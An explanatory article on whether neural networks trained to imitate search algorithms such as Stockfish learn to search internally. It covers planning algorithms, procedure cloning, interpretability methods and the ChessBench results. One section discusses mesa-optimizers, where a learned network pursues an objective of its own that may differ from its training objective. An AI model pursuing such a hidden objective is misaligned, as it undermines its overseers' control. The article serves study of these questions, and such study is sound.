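# Networks trained to imitate search algorithms, and what they compute inside

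## Search algorithms and how a network is trained to copy one

A search algorithm is a program that chooses an action by generating possible continuations, evaluating them and comparing the results. Chess engines, many route-finders and many Sudoku solvers work this way. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the output of such programs, also called planners. For example, they give a network a chess position and the move an engine chose after a long calculation, and training adjusts the network until it gives the same move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the evaluations of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of the time, and the network played fast games against humans at grandmaster level without running a search program.

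A network that imitates a planner's moves may have learned to carry out a search of its own, to reach the same answers by a different algorithm, or to approximate them with many learned patterns. Telling these apart requires knowing what the planners do and how much of it appears in the training data.

### States, actions and values

A planner starts from a state: a chess position, a location in a maze, a half-filled grid. Each available action leads to another state, and following the actions outward gives a tree with the present state at its root. For most real problems nobody can finish the tree. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. Game programs therefore stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, which scores a state as it stands. The classical kind is a weighted sum, h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + …, where the f terms measure features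 such as material or the safety of the king and the c terms are their weights. (Stockfish 16 uses a fast, specialised neural network for this job.)

A heuristic is a rule that judges a state by its features, without examining continuations. It therefore takes no account of what is about to happen. In chess, a count of the pieces can be even when one side will lose its queen next move. Search makes up for this by playing out the captures.

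The remaining part is a backup rule, which passes scores from the ends of the branches (the leaves) back to the root so that the program can rank the moves it could make now.

### Four ways to search

Minimax is the backup rule for two opposed players. Suppose a player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the first player, and the replies to B to positions worth 2 and 9. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the first player, so A is worth 3, B is worth 2, and minimax picks A. A rule that averaged the replies would give 4 to A and 5.5 to B, and would pick B. (Against an opponent who replies at random, B really is the better move.)

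Alpha-beta pruning makes the same choice as minimax with less work. Suppose the program has found that A is worth 3. If the first reply to B leads to a 2, B is worth at most 2, so the program can skip the 9. If the 9 came first, the program would have to examine both replies. A tree with w moves at each turn and depth d has w^d leaves. With the best ordering, alpha-beta examines w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 of them, which is three of the four leaves here and about two thousand of the million leaves in a tree with ten moves at each turn and depth six. A program with good move ordering can therefore search roughly twice as deep in the same time, and the strongest chess engines relied on this for decades.

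Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly, in rounds. In each round the program walks down from the root through positions already in the tree, adds one new position, and estimates its value. The original versions played random moves to the end of the game to get this estimate. The program then updates two counters, wins and visits, at every position along the path. To choose each move on the way down, it commonly picks the one with the highest w/v + C√(ln V / v), where w and v are the move's wins and visits, V is the number of visits to the position the move is played from, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried. After perhaps a thousand to ten thousand rounds, the program plays the move it has visited most.

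With enough rounds, MCTS picks A in the small tree, as minimax does, even though an evenly weighted average of the replies would favour B. MCTS also averages, but on the opponent's turns its selection rule sends more visits to replies that are good for the opponent. If nine visits in ten go to the stronger reply, A averages 3.2 and B averages 2.7.

A* (pronounced "A star") handles problems with no opponent, such as finding the shortest way through a maze. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that keeps a frontier of places the program has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed set of places it has explored from. At each step, the program takes from the frontier the place n with the smallest c(n) + h(n), where c(n) is the length of the route from the start to n and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the distance left to the goal. It moves n to the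 closed set and adds n's neighbours to the frontier, except those it already has an equally short or shorter route to. In a maze, h can be the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, ignoring walls. This estimate never exceeds the true distance, so the first route that A* completes is a shortest one. The program records the previous place on the route to each place, and reads the full route backwards from the goal.

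Depth-first search with backtracking suits puzzles in which a state either obeys the rules or breaks them. A Sudoku solver fills one empty cell at a time with a candidate digit until the grid is full or some cell has no legal digit left. If it reaches a dead end, it returns to the latest choice that still has an untried alternative, erases everything after it, and tries the alternative. Minimax programs also finish one branch before starting the next, but they need a value for every branch they do not prune, whereas the Sudoku solver can stop at the first complete grid. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true) extend backtracking by drawing forced conclusions and recording why a branch failed.

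### Three records of one decision

Someone who wants to train a network on the small tree has to decide what to write down. There are three obvious choices.

| Record | What the network learns to produce |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen move | A |
| Value of each move | A: 3; B: 2 |
| Trace | Try A. First reply 3. Second reply 5. A is worth 3. Try B. First reply 2. B is worth at most 2, stop. Choose A. |

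Training on either of the first two is answer-only training, because none of the planner's intermediate steps reach the network.

A training example that records only the answer, A, is consistent with many procedures. Minimax chooses A, but so does comparing only the first reply to each move (3 against 2) or avoiding the move with the highest-scoring reply. Averaging would also choose A if the 9 were a 5. Examples of this kind can distinguish two procedures only in positions where they choose different moves, and a training set might contain few such positions. Training sets are large, however. Ruoss and colleagues collected about 530 million chess positions, each with Stockfish's preferred move.

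The two values provide more information. A 3 and a 2 rule out plain averaging and give the margin between the moves, so the network can learn that B was only slightly worse. The values do not show which replies produced them or how many positions the planner examined. A formula applied to the starting position might yield the same numbers without considering any replies.

A single pruned search gives an exact value for A but only an upper limit for B. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this problem by running a separate 50-millisecond Stockfish search for every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion values.

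Only the trace contains the order of the steps, the branch that failed, and the point at which the planner abandoned it. But the trace is only a log of what the program did. It leaves out how the evaluation function arrived at 3, 5 and 2, and the rule that decided each next step, which the network has to infer from many examples. It also leaves out the 9, because the planner never evaluated it. The level of detail in a trace is a choice, and a coarser trace of the same search might have only one line per move, which is close to a list of values. In the experiments of Lehnert and colleagues, adding traces made the sequences that the network had to generate ten to a hundred times longer.

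### The transformer

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Ruoss and colleagues wrote each chess position as 77 tokens, roughly one for each character of a standard notation, and gave each of the 1,968 possible moves its own number.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 in the largest chess model). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which adds the result of its computation to the vectors rather than replacing them. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. Researchers usually look there for intermediate results because every layer reads from it and adds to it.

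A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only part of the network in which information moves from one token position to another. For each position, attention assigns weights to the positions it may draw on (in models that generate text, the position itself and those before it) and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the position's vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights, so one head might bring in information about a rook while another brings in information about the king it threatens. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

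After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into a probability for each possible answer. Training changes the network's parameters so that the recorded answer becomes more probable. The answer can be a value as well as a move. Ruoss and colleagues, for example, divided the chance of winning, from 0% to 100%, into 128 bins and had the network predict the bin.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. One pass is enough to output a move. For a longer answer, the network produces one token per pass. After each pass, the surrounding program appends the new token to the input, and the network runs again on the longer sequence.

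The largest chess model had 16 layers, so in one forward pass it can compute a chain of dependent steps only about as long as its stack of layers, however hard the position is. Attention heads and token positions operate in parallel, so a network could consider several moves at the same time. But it cannot carry out a thousand dependent steps one after another in one pass. If it gives the same answer as a procedure that needs those steps, it either does much of the work in parallel or uses a shortcut.

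When a network writes out its computation, the number of dependent steps has no such ceiling. It grows with the length of the text, because each new token brings another forward pass that can use everything written so far. The transformers that Lehnert and colleagues trained on A* traces wrote logs thousands of tokens long before giving a route. Anyone can check such a log line by line against the real algorithm. A search inside one forward pass would leave no log, so finding it would require measuring and altering the network's internal activations.

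### AlphaZero and procedure cloning

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is the best-known early example of a network learning from a search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies it to chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result. An MCTS of 800 rounds uses the probabilities to choose which moves to explore and the estimate to score the positions it reaches. The search usually evaluates moves better than the network does alone, so training shifts the network's probabilities towards the share of visits the search gave each move. Training also shifts the network's estimate towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides the next search.

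Starting from random play, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess against itself and then won a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game. It still searched during the match, but examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its network had been trained to copy the results of earlier searches in order to improve later ones, and the training data did not include the individual steps of those searches.

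Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, put the steps in. The usual way to imitate an expert, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action a from the state s and nothing else. Procedure cloning records a series of snapshots x₀, …, x_L from the expert's computation and trains the network to predict those first:

p(a, x | s) = p(a | x, s) · p(x₀ | s) · ∏ p(x_ℓ | x_<ℓ, s)

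with the product running over ℓ from 1 to L. At test time the network receives only the state. It has to generate the snapshots itself before it acts.

Their clearest test used mazes and breadth-first search, which explores every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Each snapshot of the search was a map of the maze marking which cells the search had visited, the action it had used to enter each one, and, once it had found the goal, which cells lay on the way back. A convolutional network (one that computes each cell's output from the cells around it) learned to turn each map into the next. On a new maze, the network ran repeatedly until it marked the agent's own cell as on the way back, and the agent then took the action recorded there.

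Yang and colleagues report 100% success on unseen layouts, compared with 0% for behavioural cloning in the larger 32-by-32 mazes. Behavioural cloning had scored close to 100% on its training mazes, so its network was big enough, but what it had learned did not generalise to new layouts.

The gap could come from the extra information procedure cloning had in training, from the far greater computation it did at test time, or from both. A third network, which had to predict the search map as a side task but still chose its action directly, helps to separate the two. It did better than plain behavioural cloning in the small mazes but not in the large ones, which suggests that training on the search data was not enough and that the network had to work through the steps before acting. Mazes suit the method, though, because one step of breadth-first search depends only on neighbouring cells, and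 convolutional networks learn that sort of rule most easily. The gain over the best earlier method was modest, at 83.9% against 78.2%, in a simulated task where two robot arms sweep particles into bowls and the expert was a hand-written script rather than a search.

For simplified Atari games, the expert was MCTS, whose full state was too unwieldy to record. Yang and colleagues kept only the best path from the finished search tree and trained the network to predict its final position, then the actions leading there in reverse order. Lehnert and colleagues later described procedure cloning in general as predicting the optimal sequence of states and actions, without the failed paths. That description fits the Atari games but not the mazes, where the maps include every dead end the search entered.

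## Why imitating a planner might produce one, and how to tell

Procedure cloning gives a network the planner's steps. Answer-only training does not, but there is a simple argument that the network will end up planning anyway:

1. A planner's answer depends on what its search finds. One pawn on a different square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder, and the planner detects this by playing out the moves.
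2. The training data contain almost none of the cases the network will meet later. Even 530 million chess positions are a negligible part of 10⁴⁷, so the network cannot rely on stored answers.
3. A network that predicts the planner's answers well in new cases must therefore compute, from the position alone, whatever those answers depend on.
4. The answers depend on search, so the network must compute something equivalent to search.

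In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (AXRP, 2024), Jenner gives an intuition for why a chess network might learn to search: humans and hand-written programs that play at a high level all do a lot of it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) guessed in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. For systems that imitate people, Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, attribute to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky the argument that if a system can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means, the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it.

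The problem with this argument is the word "equivalent", because the argument shows at most that the network's answers agree with the planner's. Even if they agree perfectly, the network may use a different procedure. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 with 99 additions, or it can calculate 100 × 101 / 2. Both methods give 5,050, so we can't tell from the result which one the program used.

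The agreement is also never perfect. To match the planner in most new cases, a network needs rules that work in most of them, and these rules may ignore much of what the planner examined. "Look for a knight move that attacks two pieces at once" is neither a memorized answer nor a search, and it applies to positions nobody has seen. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe.

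### When training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when a learned search would be worth its cost. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training supplies P bits in total. The network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. If the network itself does x bits of search whenever it runs, and building that ability uses up f(x) bits of training, then the optimization applied to each situation is

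(P − f(x)) / N + x

An extra bit of search at run time helps in all N situations, while an extra bit of tuning during training has to be divided among them. Search is therefore worth adding as long as the next bit of it takes fewer than N bits of tuning to produce. N is large in a very diverse environment, so adding search is more useful there than further tuning.

The assumption that each situation needs its own policy is weak for chess. The knight rule covers an enormous number of positions, so the training that goes into it is not split between separate situations. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a short search routine can replace a huge list of answers. But a large set of overlapping rules also compresses such a list.

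Other pressures work against search. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network by small adjustments, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no more useful than none. Limits on computing time favour heuristics learned during training. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) adds that transformer layers do not share parameters, so a transformer that evaluates positions at five successive stages of a search would have to learn the evaluation function five times.

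### Four hypotheses

A network that reproduces a planner's answers might copy the planner's procedure, compute the same quantity with another algorithm, approximate it with heuristics, or mix these. For example, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes transformers that solve path-finding problems by working from every starting point at once and expanding the set of places reachable from each, whereas A* explores one place at a time.

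| Hypothesis | Unfamiliar inputs | Harder instances | Added layers | Internal representations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's procedure | Accuracy holds if the evaluation function still works | Accuracy drops once the search needs more steps than the layers allow | Longer searches become possible | Several candidate continuations, a score for each, and a comparison |
| Another algorithm | Accuracy holds wherever that algorithm is valid | Accuracy drops at that algorithm's own limit | The limit moves, perhaps by much more than one step per layer | The algorithm's intermediate results |
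| Heuristics | Accuracy falls where familiar features stop predicting the answer | Errors increase as exceptions to the rules become more common | More and finer rules, with gains across easy and hard cases | Features of the present state, each favouring certain answers |
| Mixture | Accuracy holds for some kinds of input only | The result depends on which part decides the output | Either pattern, or both | Parts of an algorithm alongside heuristics |

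These are tendencies, and some overlap. A network that really searches could still fail on strange positions, because it uses a heuristic to evaluate the positions at the ends of its branches. Extra layers help almost any network, so it is more useful to measure which problems they help with. If a deeper network solves mazes with longer routes but does no better on short ones, that suggests it runs an algorithm with a limited number of steps.

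The mixture hypothesis can fit nearly any result unless someone specifies which part decides the output, and when. It is still a serious possibility. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a chess network that sometimes finds the winning move in its middle layers but then outputs a safer, worse one.

### Look-ahead, search and objectives

A network that does search may also be a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that do well on the training criterion. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The training criterion is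 the base objective, and the criterion the network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective.

Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" on AXRP (2021). It concerns what happens inside a system, so behaviour alone cannot satisfy it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization process.

People discussing networks that plan often merge three claims that need different evidence. The small game tree from the previous section, where move A is worth 3 and move B is worth 2, can serve as an example.

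The weakest claim is that the network looks ahead. It might represent the opponent's best reply to move A and play A because the resulting position is good, without considering move B. The claim that it searches is stronger, because the network must also examine B and compare the results. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues similarly distinguish having one plan from searching over many in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report look-ahead along a single line of play in the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, but say they did not test whether the network compares lines.

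The claim that a network pursues an objective of its own is about the criterion it uses to compare options. Finding a search inside the network doesn't show what that criterion is. A chess network could compare lines by their chance of winning, which would match its training, or by the material they gain. These criteria agree in many positions but differ when the right move is a sacrifice. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and testing it in a maze with blue doors would distinguish the two.

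In reply to Yudkowsky's argument, Cohen and Hutter also distinguish making a plan from acting on it. A planning subroutine takes in a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails has no effect unless something sends the emails. So a network could use an internal planner to predict what a person would do, without carrying out the plans it produces. The gap between planning and acting is narrower in a chess network, because the surrounding program plays the chosen move, but the only available actions are chess moves.

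The 2019 definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that for most networks it is very hard to tell whether they are optimizers. *searching for searching for search* suggests that looking for search inside networks may be too confused to be worth pursuing. That seems too pessimistic for chess and mazes, where researchers can name the candidate moves and check for them, but the objection is stronger for networks whose internal candidates might be anything.

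### Looking inside a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as the move after next, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the fact can be worked out from the activations. But the probe might be computing the fact itself, so researchers also train one on a copy of the network with random parameters. In Jenner and colleagues' experiment, the probe predicted the square of a future move with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on the random copy.

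This control rules out the possibility that the probe succeeds only because it could extract the answer from almost any scrambled version of the board, but it does not show that the trained network uses the information. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a king-safety probe that might instead be detecting the number of pieces left on the board. A failed probe is also weak evidence against search. The network could store the fact in a form the probe cannot read, or it could search over something else, such as threats to remove, and never represent complete lines of play.

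Activation patching tests whether an activation has a causal effect on the network's output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, then rerun it on the first with a single activation replaced by its value from the second. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information that differs between the inputs and affects the answer.

The choice of inputs determines what patching can find. Two unrelated chess positions differ in almost everything, so nearly any patch between them would have an effect. Jenner and colleagues instead made small changes to a position and kept those that altered the strong network's choice but barely affected a weaker network. This focuses the test on what the stronger network does beyond simple rules. They measured effects as a drop in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1.5 takes that probability from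 50% to 18%. Patching locates important information, but working out what it means takes further experiments.

In an ablation, researchers remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If performance collapses, either the network needed the component or the removal gave the remaining layers inputs unlike any in training. Removing other components of similar size helps distinguish these explanations. If performance doesn't change, the component may still matter, because other components can compensate for its loss.

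The logit lens passes activations from a middle layer through the output head, which shows what the network would output if it stopped there. Sandmann and colleagues explain that in a standard transformer, this is the same as ablating everything the later layers add. The logit lens can reveal a move that appears halfway through and later disappears. A search may have evaluated and rejected that move, or later heuristics may have outweighed it, and the logit lens cannot distinguish these cases. It can also miss information that is not yet in the form the output head reads.

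Out-of-distribution tests need no access to the network's internals. Researchers change the source, size or kind of problem and check whether the network stays accurate. If a network solves mazes of the training size but fails on slightly larger ones, it has not learned a procedure that works at every size, although it might have learned one with a limited number of steps. Success on the larger mazes rules out many narrow shortcuts, but the network could still be using any algorithm that generalizes, including one that does not search.

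### Arithmetic without the algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used most of these tools to study arithmetic, which people learn to do by algorithm at school. They examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one forward pass. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama3-8B and gave none of the models extra arithmetic training.

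Nikankin and colleagues first patched in activations from prompts with different answers, such as "21 + 17 =". They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token position, where feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. Probes could read the answer at that position with high accuracy only from layer 16 onwards. They then replaced every component outside this circuit with its average activation, and the circuit alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

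Within the feed-forward networks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep performance high. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even or falls within some interval. Several of these neurons are active for 226 − 68. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to such a pattern.

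Ablations supported this account. Removing all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts the pattern applied to, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because several patterns supported each answer. When Nikankin and colleagues instead removed neurons for all the patterns relevant to a prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of unrelated neurons. They repeated this at different stages in the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

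The model's mistakes are also consistent with it using heuristics. More heuristics applied, on average, to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Column subtraction has no comparable weakness for particular pairs of numbers.

This is a direct counterexample to inferring the expected procedure from accurate answers. It is weaker evidence about planners, because numbers up to 1,000 give only about a million pairs per operator, and overlapping rules can cover those far more easily than they can cover chess. The boundary between heuristics and algorithms is also not sharp, since a neuron that responds to a difference between 150 and 180 depends on some approximate calculation of that difference. Llama3-8B also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, while the school method works on separate digits. Nikankin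 and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might learn to do arithmetic differently.

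## Learning Stockfish's evaluations

Overlapping rules can cover a million pairs of numbers, but it is less clear that they could cover chess. The transformers Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 are a good test case because they reproduce Stockfish's evaluations fairly accurately in positions outside their training data.

The positions came from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023. After removing duplicates, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days. They released the 15.3 billion evaluations as part of a benchmark, ChessBench, and trained networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on them.

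### From centipawns to bins

Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted the scores into chances of winning with a formula from Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

If a move leaves the player one pawn ahead (+100 centipawns), the exponential term is about 0.692 and the win percentage is 100 / 1.692, or 59.1%. The network must predict which of 128 equal bins this percentage falls into. Since 0.591 × 128 is 75.6, the correct answer is bin 75, counting from 0. During training, each label also puts some weight on the neighbouring bins, so the loss is lower for an answer of 76 than for an answer of 20.

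The formula flattens out for large advantages. A score of +900, roughly the value of a queen, gives 96.5%, and everything above about +1,316 falls in the top bin. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as 100%, whether the mate was one move away or ten.

### Three targets, and a comparison outside the network

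ChessBench supports three prediction targets, and each needs a different procedure to turn the network's output into a move.

| Target | Input to the network | Move the program plays | Network runs per choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action-value | The position and one legal move | The one with the highest predicted win percentage | One per legal move |
| State-value | The position after one legal move | The one that leaves the opponent worst off | One per legal move |
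| Best move | The position | The one with the highest probability | One |

A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a program using an action-value or state-value network runs it about 30 times to choose a move. The program compares the predictions for all the legal moves, which amounts to a search one move deep with the network as its evaluation function. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes such agents as emulating a search of depth 1. Only a best-move network must choose a move in a single forward pass, and the networks behind the main results of Ruoss and colleagues all predict action-values instead.

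The program also restricts the choice to legal moves. Without this restriction, an action-value network's top-rated move among all 1,968 in the vocabulary would be legal in only 0.5% of test positions, because training never included an illegal move. A best-move network picks a legal move 99.5% of the time without the restriction.

### Playing strength

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. The 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games (a few minutes per player) against humans on Lichess, and 2299 in 228 games played almost entirely against other programs.

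Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs, with 400 games per pair, and tested each program on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A program solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270M transformer, action-value | One move deep | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
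| Leela Chess Zero, value network | One move deep | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | MCTS, 400 rounds | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Full | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | MCTS, 400 rounds | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Full | 2935 | 100.0% |

A tournament yields only relative ratings, so Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale in this table by giving the 270M network its Lichess rating against bots, 2299. The 2299 in the table is therefore not independent evidence for that rating.

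The fairest comparison is with the Stockfish setting that labelled the data, which is rated 2711. The network is rated 412 points lower, so by the standard Elo formula it would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against that setting. The network solves 95.4% of puzzles and Stockfish solves 99.8%, which means the network fails about twenty times as often. The labelling setting was also weaker than Stockfish at its best, because it had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones. The same engine was rated more than 200 points higher when its search could decide how to divide a similar amount of time among the moves.

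Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the network is rated almost 600 points higher against humans than against bots. Humans tend to resign lost games, whereas bots play on and give the network a chance to go wrong. Humans and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than humans do.

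Strong human players who reviewed the games found support for the last of these. They described the network's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices, and traced most of its losses against bots to a single blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop. The opponent advanced a neighbouring pawn one square, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened the queen's line to it, then took the bishop on the next turn. This sequence takes four moves, so even a shallow search would have found it. In another game, the network rated its own position as better while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. After one more move, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. A change this quick suggests that the network had given too little weight to the reply, although any evaluation can change as moves are played.

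"Grandmaster level" is also a generous label. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" for networks of this type. They note that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, which give a human time to calculate. The only reported games they know of against people outside Lichess are from a five-game exhibition. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a Leela network choosing each move in a single forward pass won that exhibition 5–0 against a player rated above 2100.

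### Changing the target, the depth and the teacher

To find out what the results depend on, Ruoss and colleagues trained many smaller networks, mostly with about 9 million parameters and data from one million games. The network trained to predict action-values solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the one trained on state-values and 65.7% for the one trained on best moves.

Much of this difference comes from the amount of data. One million games yield about 1.6 billion action-values but only 55 million state-values or best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks were equally strong within the margin of error, and both were about 250 Elo points above the best-move network.

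They attribute the remaining gap mainly to the labels, which record only the best move and not how good it was or how the others compared. The one-move search outside the network probably also contributes. In the tournament, Leela's value network with that search was 126 points stronger than its policy network alone, and AlphaZero's was 215 points stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the usual difference on puzzles at about 150 points. These comparisons are imperfect because policy and value outputs learn from different targets, but they suggest that a good part of the 250 points may come from this search.

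The depth experiment bears more directly on internal search, since extra layers would leave room for a longer search. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles, respectively, so the gains stop at about 16 layers. This is only weak evidence against a search that grows with every added layer, because Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, which made the deeper networks narrower, and did not report whether extra layers helped more on puzzles with long solutions. The dip at four layers also suggests that chance differences between training runs affect these figures.

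They also relabelled the data with more thinking time for Stockfish, up to half a second per move. Stockfish finds deeper tactics when it searches ten times longer, so a network able to reproduce its search should have improved. Puzzle accuracy was 84.0% with the original 50 milliseconds, 85.4% with 100, 84.3% with 200 and 83.3% with 500. The quality of the labels was not limiting the network, at least at this size. It seems to have had no way to compute whatever the longer searches added.

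The small networks also did not reproduce Stockfish's full ordering of the moves. Ruoss and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found about 0.26 for the action-value network. Many legal moves have nearly equal values, which would lower τ even for a network that imitated Stockfish very well. Still, the network was clearly better at finding a strong move than at ranking the rest.

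### Repeated positions and unfinished wins

Two failures appeared when the networks played complete games. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The network's input describes only the current position, so it can't detect a repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a check to the surrounding program. If a move would repeat a position for the third time, the program sets that move's win percentage to 50%. This prevents the immediate mistake, but the network still can't avoid a line in which the opponent will force a repetition later.

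The other failure occurs in won positions. Ruoss and colleagues show a game in which the 9M network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. Both moves were in the top bin. On later turns the network might keep switching between winning plans until the game ended in a draw or even a loss. Goldberg (2024) gives the example of two rooks against a lone king, where nearly every move keeps the win percentage at 100% but only a purposeful sequence gives checkmate.

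To fix this failure, the program uses Stockfish when the network predicts a win probability above 99% for each of its top five moves. If Stockfish confirms that all five are winning, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest. Goldberg objects that the complete program therefore uses search, contradicting the claim that it plays without any. He is right about the program, but the fix only applies once the network has reached an overwhelming advantage, equivalent to about 12.5 pawns on the Lichess formula. The fix can therefore help finish a game, but it cannot explain how the network gained that advantage.

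Neither failure is much evidence about what the network computes. Any algorithm that received only the current position would also fail where the game's history matters. The labels give a mate in three and a mate in five the same value, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would have the same trouble finishing won games.

### Does generalization show that the search was distilled?

Ruoss and colleagues argue that nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the network's strength. They conclude that training can distil an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation algorithm into a transformer.

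The evidence against memorization is good. In the ordinary test set, 14.7% of the positions were also in the training set, mostly from the opening, and were left in so as not to distort the mix of positions. But only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set. Even if the 270M network solved all of those puzzles from memory, it still solved 95.3% of the others.

The results support the conclusion if "an approximate version of the algorithm" means a function whose outputs are close to Stockfish's. They give almost no evidence that the network's steps resemble Stockfish's. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found show that a network can give accurate answers without following the expected procedure.

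The network's 16 layers are too few to carry out Stockfish's procedure as written. Goldberg estimates that Stockfish examines about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, and alpha-beta pruning has to do much of this work one step after another. If the network searches at all, it must examine far fewer positions or examine them in parallel.

Goldberg thinks the network learned to match positions to strong moves using patterns that generalize. He emphasises that the search took place when Stockfish labelled the data. The network received billions of evaluations from a superhuman engine, which no spectator could work out from the moves alone. This fairly corrects the many readers who took the result to mean that a transformer could learn chess, including how to search, by watching games, but it concerns only where the information came from. A network could learn from an engine's evaluations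 and still develop a search of its own, and neither Goldberg nor Ruoss and colleagues examined the network's activations.

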